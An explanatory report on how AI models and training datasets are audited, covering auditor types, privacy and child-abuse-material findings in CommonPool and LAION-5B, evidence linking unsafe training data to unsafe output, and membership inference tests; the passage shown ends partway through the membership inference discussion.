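# Audits of AI models and training datasets: how they trace harm and hold developers to account

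## What an AI audit is and how harm travels from research to use

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a named dataset, model or system against stated expectations, carried out to support accountability. A model is a program that learned its behaviour from examples, called its training dataset, rather than following rules written by a programmer. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, reports that automated decision systems have contributed to wrongful arrests and to wrongful refusals of welfare benefits, mortgages and kidney transplants. Such harms are hard to trace back to a decision because several organisations are usually involved. The developer builds the model, and the deployer, often a different company, uses it on people. The training data may come from another organisation.

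### What counts as an audit

This definition follows *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). Independent assessors must not have built the system, though they may work for the company that did. The target must be a concrete thing, ideally one already in use. A popular open-source model can stand in for a closed product. For example, auditors of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source code underneath it. A toy model that researchers trained for their own paper does not qualify. The expectations can range from a loose list of principles to a strict numerical threshold. Accountability means that someone faces a consequential judgement for what the system does, the legal and political sense used in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024).

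*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) uses a broader definition, in which an audit is a structured process that checks an entity's past or present behaviour against predefined standards, regulations or norms. By this definition, a company could commission an audit purely to manage its own risks, and the audit would be complete even if nobody answered for the result.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that gives models comparable scores. An auditor may use one, but a score of 80% does not show whether 80% is good enough, or who must act if it isn't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for regular audits of the leading AI companies, distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit can use both, and must end in assurance that the stated information is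 accurate or that the company meets the relevant standard. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body of AI developers, also distinguishes assessments from audits, and its guidance on "third-party assessments" leaves broader auditing out of its scope.

An in-house evaluation is a developer's test of its own work. It counts as an in-house audit only when people outside the product and engineering teams do the testing.

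Impact assessments are more open-ended than audits, and the organisation under assessment normally writes its own, as *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out. An impact assessment can discuss the trade-offs behind a release and its wider consequences for a community, whereas an audit compares a system's behaviour with an expectation and may go no further. This makes audits more precise, but a system that causes harm can pass if nobody wrote down an expectation about that harm.

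The word "audit" came to AI from two older practices. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Mökander, following the scholar Michael Power, describes its main product as comfort. Social scientists used "audit" for a field experiment on discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) traces the housing version to the 1970s, when researchers and community organisers sent people to look for homes and compared how landlords and agents treated them. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied the method to hiring by answering job advertisements with fictitious CVs; white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed "auditing algorithms" as a name for ways to detect discrimination on online platforms, and researchers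 have since extended the term to any independent assessment of an automated system. The difference between auditing to reassure investors and auditing to expose discrimination probably explains some of the disputes over who may be called an auditor.

### Targets and auditors

A dataset audit examines the data that developers use to train or test models, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model audit examines how a model, or a product built on it, behaves. It might cover YouTube's comment moderation, the models the US tax authority uses to pick returns to inspect, or a language model such as GPT-3. An ecosystem audit looks at the people and institutions around a system. In one that Birhane and colleagues cite, researchers held workshops with families and front-line workers affected by child welfare agencies' algorithms. Dataset auditors count and inspect data,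 model auditors mostly run tests, and ecosystem auditors rely on interviews, workshops and documents. Audits can also examine a developer's internal procedures, and Mökander complains that researchers who test outputs seldom talk to those who review company processes.

There are also three kinds of auditor. In-house auditors work for the developer but not on the team that built the system. Amazon's staff reviewed an experimental hiring algorithm in this way and found that it discriminated against women, and the company dropped it. Commissioned auditors are outsiders under contract. Uncommissioned auditors have no contract with the company, like the ProPublica journalists who analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending.

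The literature labels these three inconsistently, especially the commissioned audit. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls the same people "second-party" and uses "third-party" only for auditors with no contract. Raji and colleagues report a different convention, under which an independent body commissioned to do an audit counts as third-party. Their example is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Under the same convention, investigations by journalists and academics do not count as audits.

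Policy texts use "audit" in another way. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for an internal team to check safety controls and, separately, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies will hire that auditor themselves and have promised to do so by 31 December 2026, but the auditor has no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

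| Auditor | Birhane and colleagues | Raji and colleagues | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house: own staff, outside the building team | internal | first-party; internal | first-party | internal team |
| Commissioned: outsiders under contract | internal | second- or third-party; internal | second-party | independent external auditor |
| Uncommissioned: outsiders, no contract | external | external oversight, by convention not an audit | third-party | no role |

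The term "third-party audit" can mislead. When the recruitment software company pymetrics advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" of its product, many researchers objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The terms "in-house", "commissioned" and "uncommissioned" avoid this ambiguity. "Third-party" is safe only as a loose term for outside auditors, whether commissioned or not.

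### The four stages

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into discovering the harm, setting the standard, measuring, and communicating the result. In a hypothetical example, a retail chain buys a tool that ranks job applications, and a manager interviews whoever ranks highest.

A charity hears from women who met every listed requirement and never got an interview. The charity complains, and the chain hires an auditor. The auditor first decides which system, which group and what kind of loss to examine. Here the suspected harm is that the ranking keeps women from getting interviews.

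The auditor then chooses a standard, in this case the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation. It treats a group's selection rate as a warning of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule doesn't test whether equally qualified men and women get equal ranks, for instance, so a standard that does could give a different verdict.

The auditor then compares the interview rates for men and women. Of 400 men who applied, 120 got interviews, a rate of 30%. Of 250 women, 50 did, a rate of 20%. Dividing 20 by 30 gives 0.67, so the tool fails the test. If the manager had gone further down the same list and interviewed 200 men and 105 women, the rates would have been 50% and 42%, the ratio would have been 0.84, and the same model would have passed. The developer, who built the ranking, and the deployer, who chose the cut-off, are therefore each partly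 responsible for the failing ratio.

Last, the auditor reports the findings. The chain can change its cut-off, but only the tool's developer can change the ranking, and a regulator or the charity can press either of them to act. Who receives the report therefore largely determines what happens next. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) links this final stage to sanctions, arguing that accountability is incomplete without them.

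Ojewale and colleagues, who divide audits more finely, into seven stages, catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms (only 45), communicating results or pressing for change. An audit can take place before release, during a limited release or after wide adoption, and not every audit includes all the stages. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the accountability they aim for.

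### The chain from a person to a product and back

In the invented case the auditor started from the person who lost out. The faults that matter may have entered much earlier. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, map how personal information passes from the web into models, and name who acts at each point. With the product and its effects added, the chain for a photograph runs like this:

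1. **Person.** The data subject is the person in the picture. The photographer took it and usually owns the copyright.
2. **Website.** An uploader, perhaps the photographer's company, posts the picture for marketing. The data subject may never know. The site host runs the website and sets the terms for automated copying.
3. **Web archive.** A web archiver copies pages in bulk. The main one is Common Crawl, a non-profit.
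4. **Dataset.** A curator extracts image addresses and captions from the archive and filters them. An annotator adds labels, often with software, and a distributor such as the platform Hugging Face hosts the result. The release may be only a table of web addresses and captions, in which case each user runs a script that fetches the images from the web again.
5. **Model.** A dataset user, typically a developer, downloads the images and trains a model on them.
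6. **Product.** A deployer builds the model into a service, and model users work with it.
7. **Person judged or depicted.** The model subject is the person about whom the model helps to make a decision, such as a job applicant. An image generator may also depict someone.

The people whose data trains a model can also be the people harmed by its use, as when an image generator reproduces someone's photograph from its training data. Often the two groups are strangers. For example, a job applicant can lose an interview because of patterns in documents that other people wrote.

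Each link can look harmless to the people working on it, partly because the purpose changes along the way. The LAION-5B paper presents a dataset of five billion image and caption pairs for research, and advises against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. The developers of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen all disclose that they trained on parts of it. CommonPool, a successor with 12.8 billion pairs in which Hong and colleagues found identity documents and CVs, was also described by its curators as intended for academic research, but the licence on its table of web addresses permits commercial use. A reviewer who read only the dataset papers would have seen research datasets with sensible warnings.

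Collecting public data at scale can also weaken privacy. Hardly anyone will look at a photograph on an obscure page, even though it is public. Privacy scholars call this protection practical obscurity, and collecting billions of such items removes it. Many site hosts have told AI crawlers to stay away since 2023, but that was too late to keep their pages out of CommonPool, which draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022.

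Faults can also pass down the chain when a supplier updates a base model or a training dataset. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how such a change can bring new errors into a product when the deployer does not know about the change and cannot undo it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may also come from the way suppliers' technologies interact, rather than from any one of them, and appear only in use. The retail chain's ranking and its cut-off are a small example of such an interaction.

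### Why nobody seems responsible

When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's authors answered that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". The reply was accurate about where the files were stored, but it left the person to pursue a website while copies of the dataset's table of image addresses stayed in circulation. Others along the chain can answer just as readily that the archiver copied public pages, the developer used an open dataset, and the deployer bought a finished model.

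These answers often come from ignorance, which may be genuine. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality, and some do not realise that they have created a risk. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that responsibility is also spread out within single organisations, where so many teams share a decision that no one person answers for it. Dominant model providers also have the bargaining power to set terms for the deployers downstream.

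Even listing the parties involved takes work. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The resulting network, which leaves out private deals, has loops because data from a product's users often goes back to improve the model upstream.

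*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. That requires evidence on all four points, and people disagree about where an auditor should look for it first. Hong and colleagues favour the dataset, since one curator supplies many developers and fixing the dataset may do more than fixing each model in turn. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar case for starting with the developers of the most capable models, and adds that an audit of a company building on another developer's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

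Both arguments are about saving effort, and they are good but limited. Personal information in a dataset does not guarantee that a model will leak it, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, and *Frontier AI Auditing* itself calls for further checks where a system is in use. No audit of the training data or the model alone would have produced the retail chain's failing ratio, because it depended on how many people a manager chose to interview. An audit of the interviews alone would find the ratio, but would not show whether women ranked lower because of the training data, the developer's design or the job criteria the chain entered.

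## How auditors examine an open training dataset

Anyone can download an open training dataset, so outsiders can audit it without asking the curator. The auditor obtains the data, draws a sample if the whole is too large to handle, searches it for a suspected kind of content, checks the hits, estimates how many such items the full dataset contains, and compares the result with the law or with the curator's claims. Most of these steps lose some items, so published counts are usually minimums.

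The privacy audit of CommonPool's 12.8 billion image and caption pairs by Hong and colleagues goes through all six.

### From download to verified hits

Like any user of the dataset, the auditors had to download the images from the web, which they did in April 2025. They used the smallest official version, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the whole. The download failed for 21.4% of the image links, all of which had worked when the curators built the dataset in March 2023. Some images were no longer online, and some websites now refused the download script. Auditors who download the data two years later therefore see less of it than developers who downloaded it early.

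The auditors could not check 12.8 million images by eye, so they searched them with software first. One program extracted the text inside each image. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, then flagged names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Presidio often mistakes random digits for account numbers, so the auditors counted an item only after a person had confirmed it. They found passports, driving licences, birth certificates, and credit cards with their security codes. They also found 142 items that gave someone's full name together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

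Search hits can need a lot of checking, as the count of résumés shows. A search for words such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" inside images gave 3,770 hits, of which the auditors could download 3,634. They removed everything illegible or obviously fake, which left 805. They then looked for each person online, and accepted a résumé only if a public profile or news article under the same name shared at least three details with it, such as a job title, a city or a university. This confirmed 168 résumés. Most listed a phone number and an email address, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Many of the other 637 may also be real, since plenty of people have no public profile.

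What an audit finds depends on which parts of the data it searches. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool for signs that owners objected to the use of their pictures. In a version with 128 million image-caption pairs, they searched the captions, the text inside the images and the copyright field that cameras and editing software attach to image files. They found 1.22 million English-language items with some kind of copyright claim, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset. Searching only the captions would have found fewer than 100,000, because few items had a claim in more than one of the three places.

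### Scaling up from a sample

Auditors can use a random sample to estimate the number of hits in a full dataset. Suppose an auditor draws 0.1% of a dataset at random and confirms 150 hits. Each sampled item represents 1,000 items in the dataset, so the estimate for the full dataset is 150,000 hits.

Another random draw would have given a slightly different number. For rare items, the count typically varies by about its square root, here roughly 12. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, from 126 to 174 hits, or 126,000 to 174,000 items. The "95%" means that if many auditors drew their own samples and repeated the calculation, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true number.

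If an auditor finds no items of the suspected kind in a random 0.1% sample, the full dataset could still contain up to about 3,000 of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it held 3,000, each would have a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all of them were left out would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.

| Item counted | Hits | Sample | Estimate for the whole | 95% interval |
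|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 150 | 0.1% | 150,000 | 126,000 to 174,000 |
| Invented example | 0 | 0.1% | none | up to about 3,000 |
| CommonPool: verified résumés | 168 | 12.8 million pairs (0.1%) | 168,000 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| CommonPool: images with a face the blurring tool missed | 854 | 100,000 images | 109 million | 100 to 119 million |
| CommonPool: watermarked images | 106 | 955 images | 11% of images | 9% to 13% |

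Hong and colleagues' figure of "at least 136,000" résumés is the lower end of their interval. The interval is slightly wider than the simple method would give because they made several estimates at once, which raised the chance that at least one would be wrong.

The last row shows that auditors can measure a common feature with only a small sample. Lee and colleagues labelled 955 images by hand and could estimate the share with watermarks to within about two percentage points.

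The confidence interval covers only random sampling error. It does not account for résumés in other languages, text that the software could not read or links that had died by 2025. Including these would raise the estimate, so the true number of résumés could be higher than 200,000, the top of the interval.

### Testing the curators' safeguards

To protect people, CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the images, and their download script blurs every detected face unless the user turns blurring off. This gave Hong and colleagues a specific claim to test.

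The auditors took a random sample of 100,000 images and checked it with a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition. The curators' tool had marked faces in about 25,000 of the images. Rekognition flagged faces in another 1,445, and the auditors inspected each of these by eye. They found that 854 showed real people, 357 were drawings and 234 contained no face. At that rate, the curators' tool missed real people's faces in an estimated 100 to 119 million images across the full dataset. The true figure must be higher, because the auditors did not inspect images in which both detectors missed a face.

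Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name and 48 showed a child. The curators' tool missed only about one image for every 29 it marked, but in a dataset this large that leaves more than 100 million missed images.

Software for spotting watermarks did much worse. When one detector reported a watermark, it was right 97% of the time on a standard test set, but only 43% of the time on the 955 CommonPool images that Lee and colleagues had labelled. Half the images in the test set had watermarks, which are rarer on the web, and that difference alone would lower the figure to roughly 83%. The rest of the drop is largely because the detectors mistook ordinary text in web images for watermarks. LAION-5B, CommonPool's predecessor, includes a watermark score for each image, but a developer who relied on it would miss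 about half the watermarked images.

### CommonPool and privacy law

The totals hardly matter for some legal questions, because one legible credit card is enough to show that a dataset contains personal data. Hong and colleagues compared their findings with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the California Consumer Privacy Act and the Oregon Consumer Privacy Act.

Under the GDPR, a résumé or a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if anyone can view it online, and whoever processes it needs a legal basis. Nobody asked the people whose data is in CommonPool for consent, so the most likely basis is the developer's "legitimate interest", which the developer must weigh against the interests of people who never expected this use. Hong and colleagues doubt that the developer's interest would outweigh theirs. Developers cannot rely on legitimate interest for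 sensitive data, such as health information.

California's and Oregon's privacy laws exempt "publicly available" information, but Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption cannot cover CommonPool as a whole. A business must have a reasonable basis to believe that the person lawfully made the information public, and an automated crawler cannot distinguish a deliberate post from a leak. Blurring faces does not put the dataset outside these laws either, because the faces that were missed are still personal data, as are the names in captions of images with blurred faces.

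These laws do not apply equally to every organisation that handles the data. California's law covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it probably applies to a large company that trains a model on CommonPool but not to academic curators. The GDPR could apply to both. The audit's findings about the dataset's contents therefore bear more clearly on the legal duties of developers who train on it than on those of the curators who chose what went in.

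This is a legal argument, not a ruling. Hong and colleagues also want state legislatures to explicitly exclude scraped data from the exemption, which suggests they expect companies to dispute their reading of the current wording.

### Rare illegal files and LAION-5B

Random sampling fails when the items auditors are looking for are very rare. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, which has about 5.8 billion links. His team found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). A random 0.1% sample would contain, on average, one of those 1,008, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Even a good estimate of the total would be of little use to the curator,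 who has to identify each item to remove it.

For this reason auditors use hashes to compare the whole dataset with lists of known files. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file to identify it. Child-protection organisations keep hashes of images that their analysts have classified as illegal, so an auditor can look for matches without opening any images. This is almost the only option in the United States, where most researchers may not legally view such material, even to confirm a finding. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the researchers viewed none of it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view the material, confirmed matches where it could.

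A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so changing one pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash, such as those of Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches altered copies, but software has to fetch the image to compute it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used both, along with other software to find candidates. He told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking all of LAION-5B would take about 37 years. His team therefore sent PhotoDNA only the most likely entries, which numbered in the hundreds of thousands, and searched more widely with the cryptographic hashes already stored in the dataset's records.

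Such a count is too low for several reasons. The lists contain only images that an organisation has already found and classified. About 30% of the links that the team checked were dead, though they may well have worked when developers trained on the data. Cryptographic hashes miss altered copies, and PhotoDNA was used to check only a small part of the dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that dead links alone would make the true number 30% to 50% larger, and that his gut feeling was two to five times.

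LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it as soon as it heard of the report, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a further list from Thiel. It removed about 65 million other entries at the same time, which prevents people from identifying the illegal files by comparing the two versions but still lets those with old copies clean their data.

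The figure of 2,236 removed links is an upper limit only on what the three lists could find by exact matching. LAION calls it a "strict upper bound", since many of the links are probably dead, and says that it refutes claims of many thousands. LAION's own breakdown makes this hard to accept. The two organisations' lists produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, were found only through Thiel's list. If the 16.2 million official hashes missed that many links, they probably also missed others that nobody has flagged yet.

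The two sides also disagree about notice. LAION complains that Stanford had known of the findings for weeks or months, but that LAION learned of them from a journalist one day before publication and could have acted sooner. But earlier warnings had not led to quick action. 404 Media reported that someone flagged a suspicious LAION-5B entry to the hosting platform Hugging Face in August 2022, and that one of the dataset's engineers answered seven months later.

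Curators of newer datasets now use the cleaned version of LAION. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 103.8 million pairs, 46.3 million of them from LAION. Its curators kept only the LAION items that also appear in Re-LAION's stricter edition, which removed 1.29 million images, and their own filters removed another 1.19 million. Finally, they checked the 100 images most similar to a few known unsafe ones and found nothing harmful. The check sensibly targeted images the filters were most likely to miss, but the curators ran it themselves, and it was far too small to rule out rare harmful files.

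### Searching a whole text dataset

Text is much easier than images to search in full. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed part of FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages that a Swiss project had filtered to train its own language model. The index covers about 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. For every word, it lists the documents that contain it and the word's position in each. Earlier researchers had used only samples, in one case 1% of Common Crawl's files.

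Building the German part of the index took nearly eight hours, and most searches then took a fraction of a second. Searches that allow for misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds on the German text, although the paper's summary puts every search under two. To test the index, the team searched for exact passages of up to 300 words from the Swiss German data. At least 98.7% of the searches succeeded at every length. An auditor could use the same search to check whether a model is repeating its training text.

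Indexing the whole dataset removes the sampling error, but someone still has to read the matches. In a related English collection, a search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages that make the claim and pages that reject it, including a report of a court ruling. Results for a rude German phrase included joke pages and an advertisement for a mug. A list of German slurs and insults averaged more than 5,000 exact matches per term, so an auditor who wants to know how many are abusive still has to sample the matches.

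### Whether bad data produces bad models

An audit of this kind shows what a dataset contains, and the contents can do harm before anyone trains a model. Every developer who downloads an illegal image makes another copy of it. Whether the contents also cause a model to produce harmful output is a separate question. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, Thiel's report says that a model may produce illegal images by combining concepts learned from other material, and says only that the illegal files "likely" have some influence as well.

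The first attempts to answer this question compared existing models. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), by Abeba Birhane and co-authors, tested 14 models trained on either LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-text pairs, or LAION-2B, which has about two billion. It gave each model photographs of faces and a choice of labels. Among the larger models, those trained on the bigger dataset were 65% more likely to label a Black man a criminal and 69% more likely to label a Latino man one. Among the smaller models, those trained on the bigger dataset were 20% and 47% less likely to do so, respectively.

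Such a comparison cannot isolate the cause of the change, because the two datasets differ in both size and content. The effect also reversed depending on the size of the model, so the data was clearly not the only factor.

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *No Safe Dose*, which compared 17 image generators released between 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, but the developers had used different methods and often undisclosed data, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained the same image generator repeatedly, changing only the size of the dataset and the share of unsafe images in it, such as those containing violence, nudity or hate imagery. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts written to elicit unsafe content, and software judged the results.

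When the training data contained no unsafe images, 16.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. That figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. So the training data does affect the output, and most of the increase occurred by the 5% level. The effect appeared only with the hostile prompts; with ordinary ones, about 1% of pictures were unsafe whatever the training data.

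The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of a model's output was unsafe when the dataset held 7.9 million images, and 26.2% when it held one million. An audit that reports only the number of unsafe images therefore omits their share, which best predicts a model's general behaviour.

Cleaning the data reduced unsafe output but did not eliminate it. After the team removed every image flagged by any of four automated judges, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe. The figure was 23.1% when they trained on real web photographs instead of the mostly computer-generated images used in the rest of the experiment, again with the unsafe ones removed. Further training on a small, entirely safe set of photographs then raised the cleanest model's unsafe output by 8.7 points. A developer can therefore release a model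 that fails an audit even though its original training data passed one.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that unsafe data leads to unsafe output, but its results do not apply directly to LAION-5B's illegal files. Friedrich and colleagues did not study illegal material, and the 1,008 validated items are about 0.000017% of that dataset, a share some 70,000 times smaller than the 1.2% in the experiment. Such a small share probably has little effect on a model's overall behaviour, but a single image can still matter if the model memorises it. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have got Stable Diffusion and Imagen to reproduce individual training images almost exactly, and Thiel warns that some victims' images appear in LAION-5B repeatedly.

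### How the curators reply

LAION first responded in December 2023 as it had in the case of the medical records, saying that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". US law on such links is unclear, according to 404 Media. But the links are meant for downloading the images, and Thiel told the outlet that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset also had the illegal files, unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

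Publishing only links also makes audits harder. An image's address often leads to a storage or delivery company rather than to the page where the image appeared. Lee and colleagues found this for about 46% of the items from CommonPool's 50 largest sources, so nobody could look up the terms the owner had set. They recommend that curators publish the page address too.

CommonPool's curators said their purpose was academic and disclosed that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They deserve credit for the disclosure, but it doesn't restrict how anyone uses the dataset. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote, and some people who posted on the project's support page said they were downloading the data for a company. It is unknown whether those companies were doing research or building products.

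The curators' best argument is that openness made the audits possible. LAION says that anyone can inspect and improve an open dataset, whereas the makers of closed models reveal neither their data nor how they chose it. Thiel told Hendrix that his team could examine the data only because LAION had published it, and that he suspects other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. But openness does not explain why LAION released the dataset without first checking it against the hash lists. Thiel believes this check would have caught every known illegal file, and LAION now recommends it to other laboratories.

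Some developers have denied or qualified their use of LAION-5B. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset, and that another company, RunwayML, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Google said that it had never trained Imagen on LAION-5B, and that only the first research model, which it never released, was trained on the smaller LAION-400M. This contradicts Hong and colleagues, who list Imagen among the models trained on LAION-5B. An audit of the dataset cannot resolve the disagreement, because the dataset contains no record of who trained on which part.

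## How auditors test for training data the developer does not disclose

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, so an auditor who suspects that a model was trained on a particular book or dataset has to look for traces of it in the model's behaviour, or rely on what a court or a law makes the developer reveal. Tests of the model can sometimes show that a developer used a whole collection, or a text that the model can recite. They are much weaker for a document that appeared in the training data only once.

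### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. With a language model, the usual starting point is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a document of T tokens,

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

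where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Training lowers the loss on the training documents, so a low loss is a hint of membership. It is only a hint, because a standard legal notice is easy to predict even for a model that never saw that copy. The auditor therefore compares the loss with the model's loss on similar documents that the developer cannot have used, or with the loss of a second "reference" model that never saw the document.

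The auditor then sets a threshold and flags every document whose score passes it. The true positive rate is the share of training documents ("members") that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

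A test can have a good AUROC and still be useless as evidence for an accusation. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 candidate documents, 200 of which were in the training data. The auditor's test has a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 3.8%, the main result of a 2026 experiment described below. It would flag about 8 of the 200 training documents and 998 of the 99,800 others, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. Even if the test caught all 200 training documents at the same false positive rate, about five in six flags would be wrong.

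| Members among 100,000 candidates | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

In a real dispute the auditor usually doesn't know which row applies.

### From near-chance results to a controlled experiment

Several early tests reported an AUROC of about 0.8, but they had compared older documents with ones written after training ended, so a test could score well by picking up differences in date and subject. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) removed that advantage and ran five tests on open models with public training data and up to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The AUROC stayed below 0.6 for almost every kind of text. One explanation is that developers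 train on enormous datasets and usually go through them only about once. Another is that "unseen" text is rarely all new. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data.

These tests used little compute, so a stronger one might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on different random subsets of the data to learn how a model's loss on a document differs when the document is left out. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUROC still stayed below 0.7. It rose with repetition, from 0.620 when they trained one small model once on all the data to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half the data.

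*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published both the training data and its exact order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They then re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents replacing some of the original text. The model from the institute's own run, trained on otherwise identical data, served as a better reference model than any real auditor would have.

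Training on a document once left a small but clear trace. In 85% of 4,832 pairs of new documents, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. The average difference in loss was 0.022, equivalent to raising the probability of each token by about 2%. The test had an AUROC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it identified only 3.8% of the documents that had been in the training data. Without a reference model, the best AUROC was 0.566.

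Scientific papers were easier to detect when they had been inserted more often. At the same false positive rate, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were also easier to detect, with 52% caught when the threshold was set using other posts from that site.

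Evidence about a collection adds up much faster. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the collection was in the training data, at the usual 5% significance level. Reaching the same chance took 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model, which is closer to what an outsider could get.

These numbers depend on comparing texts of the same kind. Banaei and colleagues compared unseen StackExchange posts with 13 papers they had never inserted into the training data, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Training on other papers had made all papers of that kind easier to predict, and this effect was nearly twice as large as that of inserting the paper itself. A publisher who made the same mistake might show only that a model was trained on many articles like the publisher's.

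### Whether membership inference can prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that these attacks, which test whether a model was trained on a given document, cannot prove that it was, however good the tests become. To accuse a developer fairly, an auditor must know how often the test would flag the document if the developer had not used it. Finding that rate would require training models without the document but otherwise like the real one. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data or the training method, and could hardly afford the computing.

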